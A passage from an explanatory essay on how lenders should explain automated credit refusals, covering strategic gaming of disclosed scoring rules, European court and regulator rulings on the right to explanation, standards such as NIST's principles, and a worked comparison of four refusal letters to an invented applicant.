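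The bank may not need to limit itself to features that cause repayment. Miller and colleagues show that other features can also encourage improvement, if the easiest way to change them is to change something that does cause repayment. For example, a record of late payments is mostly a symptom of money trouble. But creditors keep that record, so the applicant's easiest way to a clean one is to organise her finances and pay on time.

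### Do firms exaggerate the threat?

In *The algorithm game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) examine gaming and countermeasures in credit scoring, hiring, criminal investigation and corporate reputation management. They find that the law encourages some of these strategies and discourages others, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and autonomy.

The risk of gaming is a legitimate reason to limit disclosure. If applicants who lie get loans and default, the bank will charge honest borrowers more. People with good advice will game the formula better than people without it. A bank that can't keep its criteria secret may also switch to features that nobody can change, such as age, leaving refused applicants with fewer ways to qualify.

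*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, a law review article, argues that people can game decisions in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. It recommends asking how closely a feature is tied to what the decision-maker really wants to know, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it would lead to wrong decisions. For the invented bank, the answers might be:

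| Feature | Could she change the figure without becoming a safer borrower? |
|---|---|
| Income | Hardly, if the bank sees her wages on her statements |
| Debt repayments | Partly, by borrowing privately |
| Late payments | Hardly, because her creditors report them |
| Time at address | Easily on a form; less easily if the bank checks official records |

The risk of gaming is therefore a weak reason not to disclose that income and late payments affect the decision. It is a better reason to check addresses or give them less weight.

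*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) goes further and identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm gains by disclosing its algorithm. In the paper's hiring model, an employer that announces which skills it values gives applicants a reason to acquire them, and the employer's predictions can even become more accurate. The model leaves out privacy and competition, so a firm that gains from disclosure in the model might still have a commercial reason to keep its algorithm secret.

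The legal scholar van den Boom, in *The right to game AI-systems*, proposes treating gaming as a legitimate way to contest decisions in areas such as insurance, health and welfare. If it is indefensible for the bank to count time at an address, someone who stays registered at her parents' home is arguably just avoiding an injustice. But gaming helps only people who are able and willing to do it, and the bank never learns that anyone objected.

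### An experiment with phones in Kenya

The best field evidence comes from *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025). In Kenya, many lenders decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid rewards, and 1,557 people in Nairobi installed it.

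The researchers first paid people to change each habit, to measure how easily they could do so. They estimated that paying one US cent per action would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week, but to make only two more calls and receive about one more. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to change found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

In the main part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about ten dollars, if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some knew only the target, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn for different behaviour. The app gave the formula in whole numbers, such as five shillings for every ten calls, because people in focus groups had trouble with decimals, according to Björkegren and colleagues' 2026 online appendix.

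The rule for high earners rewarded making calls and penalised sending texts. Participants who didn't know this tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, but these changes were too small to be statistically reliable. Across all the rules, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction when the rule was secret, while 75% went in the right direction when it was public.

The researchers compared a standard rule with one that anticipates gaming. For high earners, that second rule cut the penalty for each text by almost three quarters, because texts are so easy to change, but hardly changed the reward for calls. The table shows the typical difference between the payment each rule made and the payment the person should have received:

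| | Rule secret | Rule public |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rule that anticipates gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23% compared with keeping it secret. A lender that instead published the rule that anticipates gaming would see an increase of only 9.3% over the secret standard rule. Both figures are averages over several targets, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. For the high-earner rule alone, the experiment was too small to show a clear difference between the two methods.

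These figures probably overstate what a bank risks with an ordinary refusal letter. Participants received the complete formula and a calculator, whereas most letters name only a few reasons. Phone habits are also unusually easy to fake, and they explained less than 3% of the variation in income. And since nobody earns more by making more calls, any change in behaviour was gaming. If a lender published criteria such as debts, some applicants would respond by improving their finances. But the experiment was short, and people might find easier tricks if a rule stayed in use for years.

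The researchers also simulated two common defences. Removing every easily changed feature can discard useful information, since some of the most revealing features, such as average battery level, are easy to manipulate. Refitting the model repeatedly as people adapt worked well for about four rounds, but then the predictions got worse.

### Benefits, borrowers and job interviews

Gaming can be expensive for real programmes. An earlier version of the Kenyan paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), cites a study of a Colombian benefits programme in which manipulation grew to the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget after local officials learned the eligibility rule. Another study it cites found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport them by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. The Colombian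 case points to the risk from insiders, since an official who fills in forms for a whole town can do far more damage than one applicant who reads her own letter.

Other responses are harder to classify as gaming. The same paper cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for larger loans was one of the five most common reasons for saving in digital accounts. Someone who saves for that reason has still saved the money and may be better able to repay.

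Secrecy doesn't necessarily keep people honest either. *From Opacity to Transparency*, which reports eight studies of recruitment, found that job interviewees presented themselves more deceptively when an algorithm evaluated them than when a human did. Transparency reduced deception to about the level seen with human evaluators. Perhaps people who don't know what counts exaggerate everything. However, evaluators who saw AI scores relied on them instead of their own judgment, even though the scores did not distinguish honest interviewees from deceptive ones. An employer that discloses its criteria still has to check what applicants tell it.

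### When is disclosure risky?

Before publishing its criteria, the bank should find out which features are easy to fake. Asking people gives only a rough guide. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people how easily Kenyans could change various phone habits, and their answers correlated at only 0.30 with the costs measured in the experiment. The bank would learn more by giving a few people its loan formula and paying them to find ways to cheat.

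Checks can deter people from lying even when lying is easy. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the risk of an audit as the missing lever. Suppose a false address gets someone a loan worth 300 euros to her, the bank checks one application in ten, and getting caught costs her 3,000 euros. Her expected gain from lying is 270 euros and her expected penalty is 300, so on average she loses 30 euros. The bank could then publish how many points it gives for time at an address without checking everyone. But the penalty must fall only on people who lied, not on someone who misremembered when she moved in.

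Letting people apply repeatedly makes gaming easier and secrecy less useful. If an applicant can apply online every day, she can enter two years at her address, then five, then ten, and learn what works without seeing the formula. The bank can limit attempts, or compare each application with earlier ones and question an applicant whose stated time at an address has grown by eight years in a week.

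Professional fraudsters change the calculation most. An applicant who intends to repay compares the cost of a lie with the 300 euros the loan is worth to her. A fraudster who borrows 10,000 euros and never intends to repay can spend thousands on forged documents and still profit. He can also apply under many names, learn from each refusal, and lose little when he has to abandon one false identity. Telling the applicant which mismatch in her documents triggered a check would be harmless, but the same information could be valuable to him.

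The law allows for this in several ways:

- Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU and national law restrict the right of access where this is necessary and proportionate to prevent or detect crime.
- The AI Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit assessment, so the right to explanation in Article 86 does not normally apply to them.
- The Digital Services Act does not require a statement of reasons for deceptive commercial content that someone posts in bulk.
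- Under both European and American rules against money laundering, a bank may not tell a customer that it has reported her to the authorities as suspicious.

Each exemption can also leave an innocent person without an explanation, and a wrongly suspected customer may need one more than somebody who narrowly missed a threshold. A lender can often tell that customer something useful without revealing how it detects fraud. The American sample form for credit refusals lists "unable to verify residence" as a possible reason. If that is the real reason, the lender can state it and ask for a tenancy agreement. This tells an honest applicant what to send and reveals only that the lender checks addresses.

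## How is an explanation judged adequate?

Whether an explanation is adequate depends on who reads it and what they need it for. A bank's reason "Unable to verify residence" is adequate for an applicant who can send in a tenancy agreement, but not for one who wants to know why the bank cares where she lives. People who judge explanations professionally also apply different tests. A court mostly considers whether a person can use the explanation to exercise her rights, while a computer scientist is more likely to check whether it matches the model.

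### What courts and authorities have accepted

In March 2022, the Swedish data protection authority fined the bank Klarna over how it informed people about its automated credit decisions. Mike (2026) reports in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data the bank used, such as contact and financial details. The authority held that Klarna also had to disclose which circumstances always lead to a refusal.

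This test is clear and works for lenders with fixed rules, such as refusing everyone under 18, but it works less well for lenders that use scores. At the invented bank, even twelve late payments in a year would not guarantee a refusal, because someone with no debts, an income of 6,000 euros a month and ten years at the same address would still score 490. A complete list of the combinations that lead to refusal would amount to the scoring formula.

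Klarna's notice was meant for people who had not yet applied. Courts have mostly dealt with people who already had a bad result, and they have not all asked for the same thing:

| Case | Explanation in question | Adequate? | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dun & Bradstreet, Austria, 2019 | A score and a statement that certain data had "equal weighting" | No | CK could not see the logic, and the company gave no adequate reason for withholding it |
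| Klarna, Sweden, 2022 | A list of the types of data used | No | Nothing about what leads to a refusal |
| Ride-hailing drivers, Amsterdam, 2023 | The general weight of each factor | Yes | The court did not require the weights in each driver's own case |
| Credit bureau, Bayreuth, 2025 | The data used, and the score without each item | Yes | The court thought the woman could do nothing with the algorithm itself |
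| SCHUFA, Wiesbaden, 2025 | The factors ranked by their influence on her score, and the effect of changes in her data | Yes | She could follow her own result while the formula stayed secret |

The companies lost when they disclosed the inputs to a decision without connecting them to the outcome. In the cases marked "yes", the courts described what a company had to supply, but none approved a letter that a company had already written, so these cases contain no model text for a bank to use.

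The Amsterdam reading comes from *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, which reports that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. That reading is probably out of date, because in 2025 the CJEU required an account of the procedure actually applied to the person's own data, and a model's general weights can mislead them about how it was applied. As the same paper points out, income may carry half the weight overall even though credit history decided a particular case.

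Scholars draw different lessons from Metikoš and Ausloos's *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (2024), a study of European case law. Mike cites it for the view that courts consistently want explanations that are specific to the decision and useful for contesting it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* cites it for the view that courts do not generally require an explanation of exactly how a result came about. Both can be right if courts want specific but not exhaustive explanations.

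The largest penalty so far involved explanations that were mostly missing, so it gives companies little guidance on how good an explanation has to be. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's software could suspend drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings, and the authority found that the company had neither informed them properly nor given them adequate human review. Uber said it would appeal. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists the ban on solely automated decisions and the duty to inform people when collecting their data as the legal basis.

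Courts also seldom test whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court became suspicious of Dun & Bradstreet's explanation only because it contradicted the refusal. A false explanation consistent with the refusal would have been much harder to notice.

### What legal experts made of the usual methods

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists in AI and law to assess explanations of a fictional bank's credit decision under the GDPR. Some explanations were SHAP values, and others were contrastive, presenting similar cases with a different outcome. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

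The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They had mixed views on legality, and the researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' judgments depended largely on whether the explanation would allow the applicant to exercise her rights, which is close to the standard the CJEU later adopted. The researchers designed the study while the AI Act was still a draft.

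If people who work on AI and law struggle with these explanations, most people who are refused a loan will too. However, the experts were judging the output of explanation methods, which a bank can turn into a few plain sentences. Their views also cannot settle what the law requires, because there were only nine of them and they were hand-picked.

Most of the academic literature meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so, according to a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, described in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in the field, suggests one cause. It used a language model to analyse 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Without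 such a definition, it is hard to show that a method meets a legal standard.

### Are technical explanations a "regulatory fiction"?

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Łukasz Górski argues that companies can satisfy transparency rules with technical explanations that give consumers nothing to act on. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance without substantive effect, and thinks better versions of the same methods would not help. More disclosure would not solve the problem either, because a consumer who received the source code, the weights and the training data would still not know what to do.

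The argument rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the *context of justification*, which is the set of reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that leads from them to the judgment, but nobody expects her to report the mental process that led her there. If she relied on an expert witness, she cannot simply write that the expert had decided, and a bank that relied on a credit bureau should likewise not simply write that the bureau's score was low. Górski wants lenders to set out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual rules that apply, and to argue from these to the decision.

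The invented bank might write:

> You already repay 1,000 of the 2,500 euros you earn each month, and you have paid late twice in the past year. We do not lend to people who seem to be struggling to keep up with their debts.

This is much better than "debt repayments: −120", and it gives the applicant something to argue with. She could reply that her employer had paid her wages late.

The best reply to Górski is that a justification can be convincing without giving the real reason. If the model refused a loan applicant because of her postcode, the bank could still send her a paragraph about her debts. Judges may rationalise too, but a higher court can overturn a judgment whose stated reasons don't support it. A private lender is usually free to refuse a loan, so no court tests its reasons in this way. Someone therefore still has to run the model to find out whether her debts affected the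 decision.

The methods Górski criticises also do not have to produce numbers. A technical search can produce a sentence anyone can read, such as "We would have approved your application if you had made no late payments." The CJEU has already ruled that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation.

Górski accepts that technical explanations are useful to developers, and cites European guidance on automated decisions for what a justification should contain. Under that guidance, a company should explain which categories of data it uses, why they are relevant, how it builds its profiles, why the profiles are relevant and how it uses them to make a decision about the person. A bank could cover most of this in a standard text sent to everyone, but that text would only appear to justify each decision. It would be better for the bank to use the technical tests to establish the true reasons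 for a decision, then explain in ordinary language why it thinks those reasons matter.

*An Uninterpretable Right* goes further than Górski, arguing that rights to explanation are a reassuring but misleading response to a deep mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. That may be true of explanations that present a model as if it had weighed arguments. The mismatch matters less for the claim that the model refuses the applicant with the late payments and approves her without them, because anyone with access to the model can test that claim without knowing how, or whether, the model reasons.

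### Technical measures and user tests

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) tries to connect technical measures directly to legal duties. A legal expert sorted the Act's explanation requirements by, among other things, whom they address and what someone has to explain. The researchers then decided whether each requirement makes each of three properties mandatory or desirable, or leaves it open. The properties are faithfulness, *robustness* (whether people with nearly identical records get nearly identical reasons) and *complexity* (how much the reader has to take in, such as the number of features).

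The result is a ranking of explanation methods by their potential for legal compliance. The ranking could help a bank choose software, but two lenders can use the same method and send very different letters.

The properties can also conflict. Suppose the invented bank takes another 30 points from anyone who has both a debt ratio above 35% and a late payment. Two applicants with one late payment each and debt ratios of 35% and 36% are nearly identical, but only the applicant at 36% loses the 30 points. A faithful explanation has to treat them differently, so it will do badly on robustness.

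Measuring the three properties will not reveal that a late payment belongs to somebody else. If the bank puts a stranger's payment record into the model, an explanation that cites late payments is still perfectly faithful, because the measures compare the explanation with the model and the mistake happened before the model ran.

User tests can detect confusion that technical measures miss, but an explanation may score well on them because it discourages people from challenging a decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about research at University College Dublin, reports that explaining how the AI worked increased people's trust in court rulings and reduced their intention to appeal. Such an explanation would score well on a test of trust even if some of the people it discouraged would have won their appeals.

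### What standards documents add

In 2021, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published four principles of explainable AI:

1. The system provides evidence or reasons for its results.
2. The people who are meant to use the explanation can understand it.
3. The explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the result.
4. The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its result.

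The fourth principle covers the limits of what a model can reliably judge, which refusal letters usually leave out. For example, if an applicant has just arrived from another country and the bank's model was trained only on data from people with local credit records, her score may mean very little. The bank should tell her so, and ideally have an employee assess her application instead.

NIST recognises that accuracy and understanding can conflict, since a detailed explanation may be accurate but too hard for some readers to follow. It doesn't say how much of one a bank may give up for the other. An explanation could also meet all four of NIST's principles without giving the applicant a way to correct data or challenge the result.

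The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, in 2025. It describes what different groups may want from an explanation and the approaches that can meet those needs. This can help a developer plan a system, but the specification does not set a minimum standard for explanations in refusal letters.

European standards for the AI Act are still to come, and they may not define an adequate explanation. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, note that the Act imposes duties without concrete technical requirements, and that harmonised standards will fill in the details of Articles 9 to 15 and 17. Those articles cover matters such as risk management, documentation and the information a supplier gives the organisation that uses its system. The right to an explanation is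 in Article 86, so a supplier could meet every standard while a bank using its system still had to work out for itself what to write to an applicant.

### Six questions about a letter

Between them, these tests cover most of what an applicant needs. They can be put as six questions:

| Question | How to measure it | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | Make the stated change and rerun the same version of the model | The bank, or an auditor or authority with access |
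| Is it about her case? | Check whether people refused for other reasons got the same text | Anyone who can compare letters |
| Is it complete enough? | Calculate how much of the gap in her score the stated reasons cover, and look for omitted factors | The bank, or an auditor or authority with access |
| Can she understand it? | Ask readers like her questions that have right answers | The bank or an independent researcher |
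| Can she use it to correct or challenge the decision? | Put an error in test files and count how many readers find it and get it corrected | Consumer advisers, researchers or an authority |
| Does it arrive in time? | Compare its date with the last day on which a correction would still help her | Anyone who knows both dates |

The applicant is the best judge of whether the letter arrived in time, because only she knows when the flat she wants will be sold.

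Completeness can be put as a number. If $\phi_k$ is the number of points that feature $k$ adds or takes off compared with a reference group, and $R$ is the set of reasons in the letter, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_{k\in R}\phi_k}{\sum_{k}\phi_k}$$

The applicant scored 110 points below the average applicant, with 40 of those points lost for late payments and 30 for debts. A letter that gives these two reasons covers 70 of the 110 points, or 64%. Adding her income raises this to 82%, and adding how long she has lived at her address raises it to 100%.

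However, the figure depends on which applicants she is compared with. Applicants who only just pass scored 40 points more than she did. Compared with them, she lost 41 points for late payments and debts, which is 103% of the gap. The figure exceeds 100% because her time at the address counts slightly in her favour. None of the laws discussed earlier sets a minimum percentage, and a minimum would mean little without a fixed comparison group.

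Completeness also conflicts with brevity. Four reasons fit in a letter, but if the model uses several hundred features, covering 95% of the gap might take dozens of reasons. A short letter with a link to the rest resolves this only if the applicant can see the details immediately, without having to request them and wait a month.

Simplifying an explanation can make it false. "You were refused because of your late payments" is easier to read than "We would have approved your application if you had made no late payments and everything else had been the same." But the shorter version suggests that nothing else could have got the applicant the loan, even though earning 500 euros more would also have been enough.

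Checking an explanation also takes time. A bank can send an automatic letter within seconds of a refusal, but an independent check that the reasons are true may take days, and going to court takes far longer. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that complied with the CJEU's ruling. That deadline, though quick for the end of a lawsuit, would be slow for someone just refused a mortgage.

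### Four letters to the applicant

The invented bank could send the applicant who scored 440 any of these letters.

**The bare refusal:**

> You did not meet our criteria.

**The formula:**

> We calculate scores as follows: 500 + 0.04 × monthly income in euros − 3 × debt repayments as a percentage of income − 25 × late payments in the past year + 5 × years at the current address (at most 10). We approve applications that score at least 480.

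**The two reasons:**

> We refused your application mainly because you paid late twice in the past year and because your debt repayments take up 40% of your income.

**The full letter:**

> We refused your application mainly because you paid late twice in the past year and because your debt repayments take up 40% of your income. You lost the most points on these two factors compared with our average applicant. We used the following information: a monthly income of 2,500 euros, monthly debt repayments of 1,000 euros, two years at your current address, and late payments to Example Telecom on 3 March and Example Energy on 9 June, both reported by Example Credit Bureau. We would have approved your application if you had made no late payments and everything else had been the same. If any of this is wrong, or if there is something we should know about it, you can write to Anna Berg at the address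 below. She can change the decision and will answer within a week. We will keep your application open for 30 days.

Assume that the bank has tested its statements and sends each letter on the day of the refusal. All four are then in time, though only the full letter gives the applicant a date by which she can still change the result. On the other questions, they compare like this:

| | Bare refusal | Formula | Two reasons | Full letter |
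|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | Yes, but it contains almost nothing to check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it about her case? | No | Only after she adds her data | Yes | Yes |
| Is it complete enough? | No | Yes for the rule, no for her data | Partly | Yes for most purposes |
| Can she understand it? | The words, but not the decision | If she is comfortable with arithmetic | Yes | Yes, if she reads it all |
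| Can she use it to correct or challenge the decision? | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The bare refusal only informs her of the result. It might do for someone who withdrew her application yesterday, but hardly for anyone else.

The letter with the formula is the most useful for planning. She can work out that cutting her repayments to 665 euros a month would be enough, or check whether a better-paid job in another city would make up for the points she would lose by moving. A journalist or consumer adviser could also use the formula to question the bank's criteria. But suppose both late payments on her file are a stranger's and she doesn't know they are there. She would calculate 490 and assume that the bank had added up her points incorrectly, so she would know there was an error but not where it was.

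From the letter with the two reasons, she would notice the stranger's payments immediately. This letter suits someone who wants a quick answer and already knows how to complain. It does not name the creditors, so she would have to ask who they are before she could dispute anything. She also could not tell whether removing the late payments would get her the loan.

The full letter is the best for contesting the decision because it gives the applicant the disputed facts, their source, their effect and the name of someone who can act on them. It is less useful for planning, because she might spend a year keeping a clean payment record when paying off an old loan would have qualified her the following month. The bank could add that second route, but this would make the letter longer.

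None of the letters would satisfy the complainant in Hesse, who wanted to know why a flat should matter at all. A bank can answer that question better in a public document that gives its default rates and its reasons for using each factor, so that experts can examine them.

Every letter has to be true, be about her case, and arrive in time, and a good layout should not make up for failing any of these conditions. Adding up points from the table would let it do so. Suppose an auditor gives each letter up to two points for each of the six questions, with one point for "partly". The two reasons would get 10 out of 12. A version of the full letter with false reasons would also get 10, because it would lose only the two points for truth.

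Beyond those conditions, the ranking depends on what she wants to do. The formula should come first if she accepts the refusal and wants a loan next year, but the full letter should come first if the late payments are not hers. To combine the two rankings, an auditor would have to decide how many people are in each position, which the bank doesn't know when it writes to her. The bank can still compare two drafts that serve the same purpose. For example, it could test two drafts of the full letter by adding a stranger's late payment to some test files and seeing which draft leads more readers to report it.
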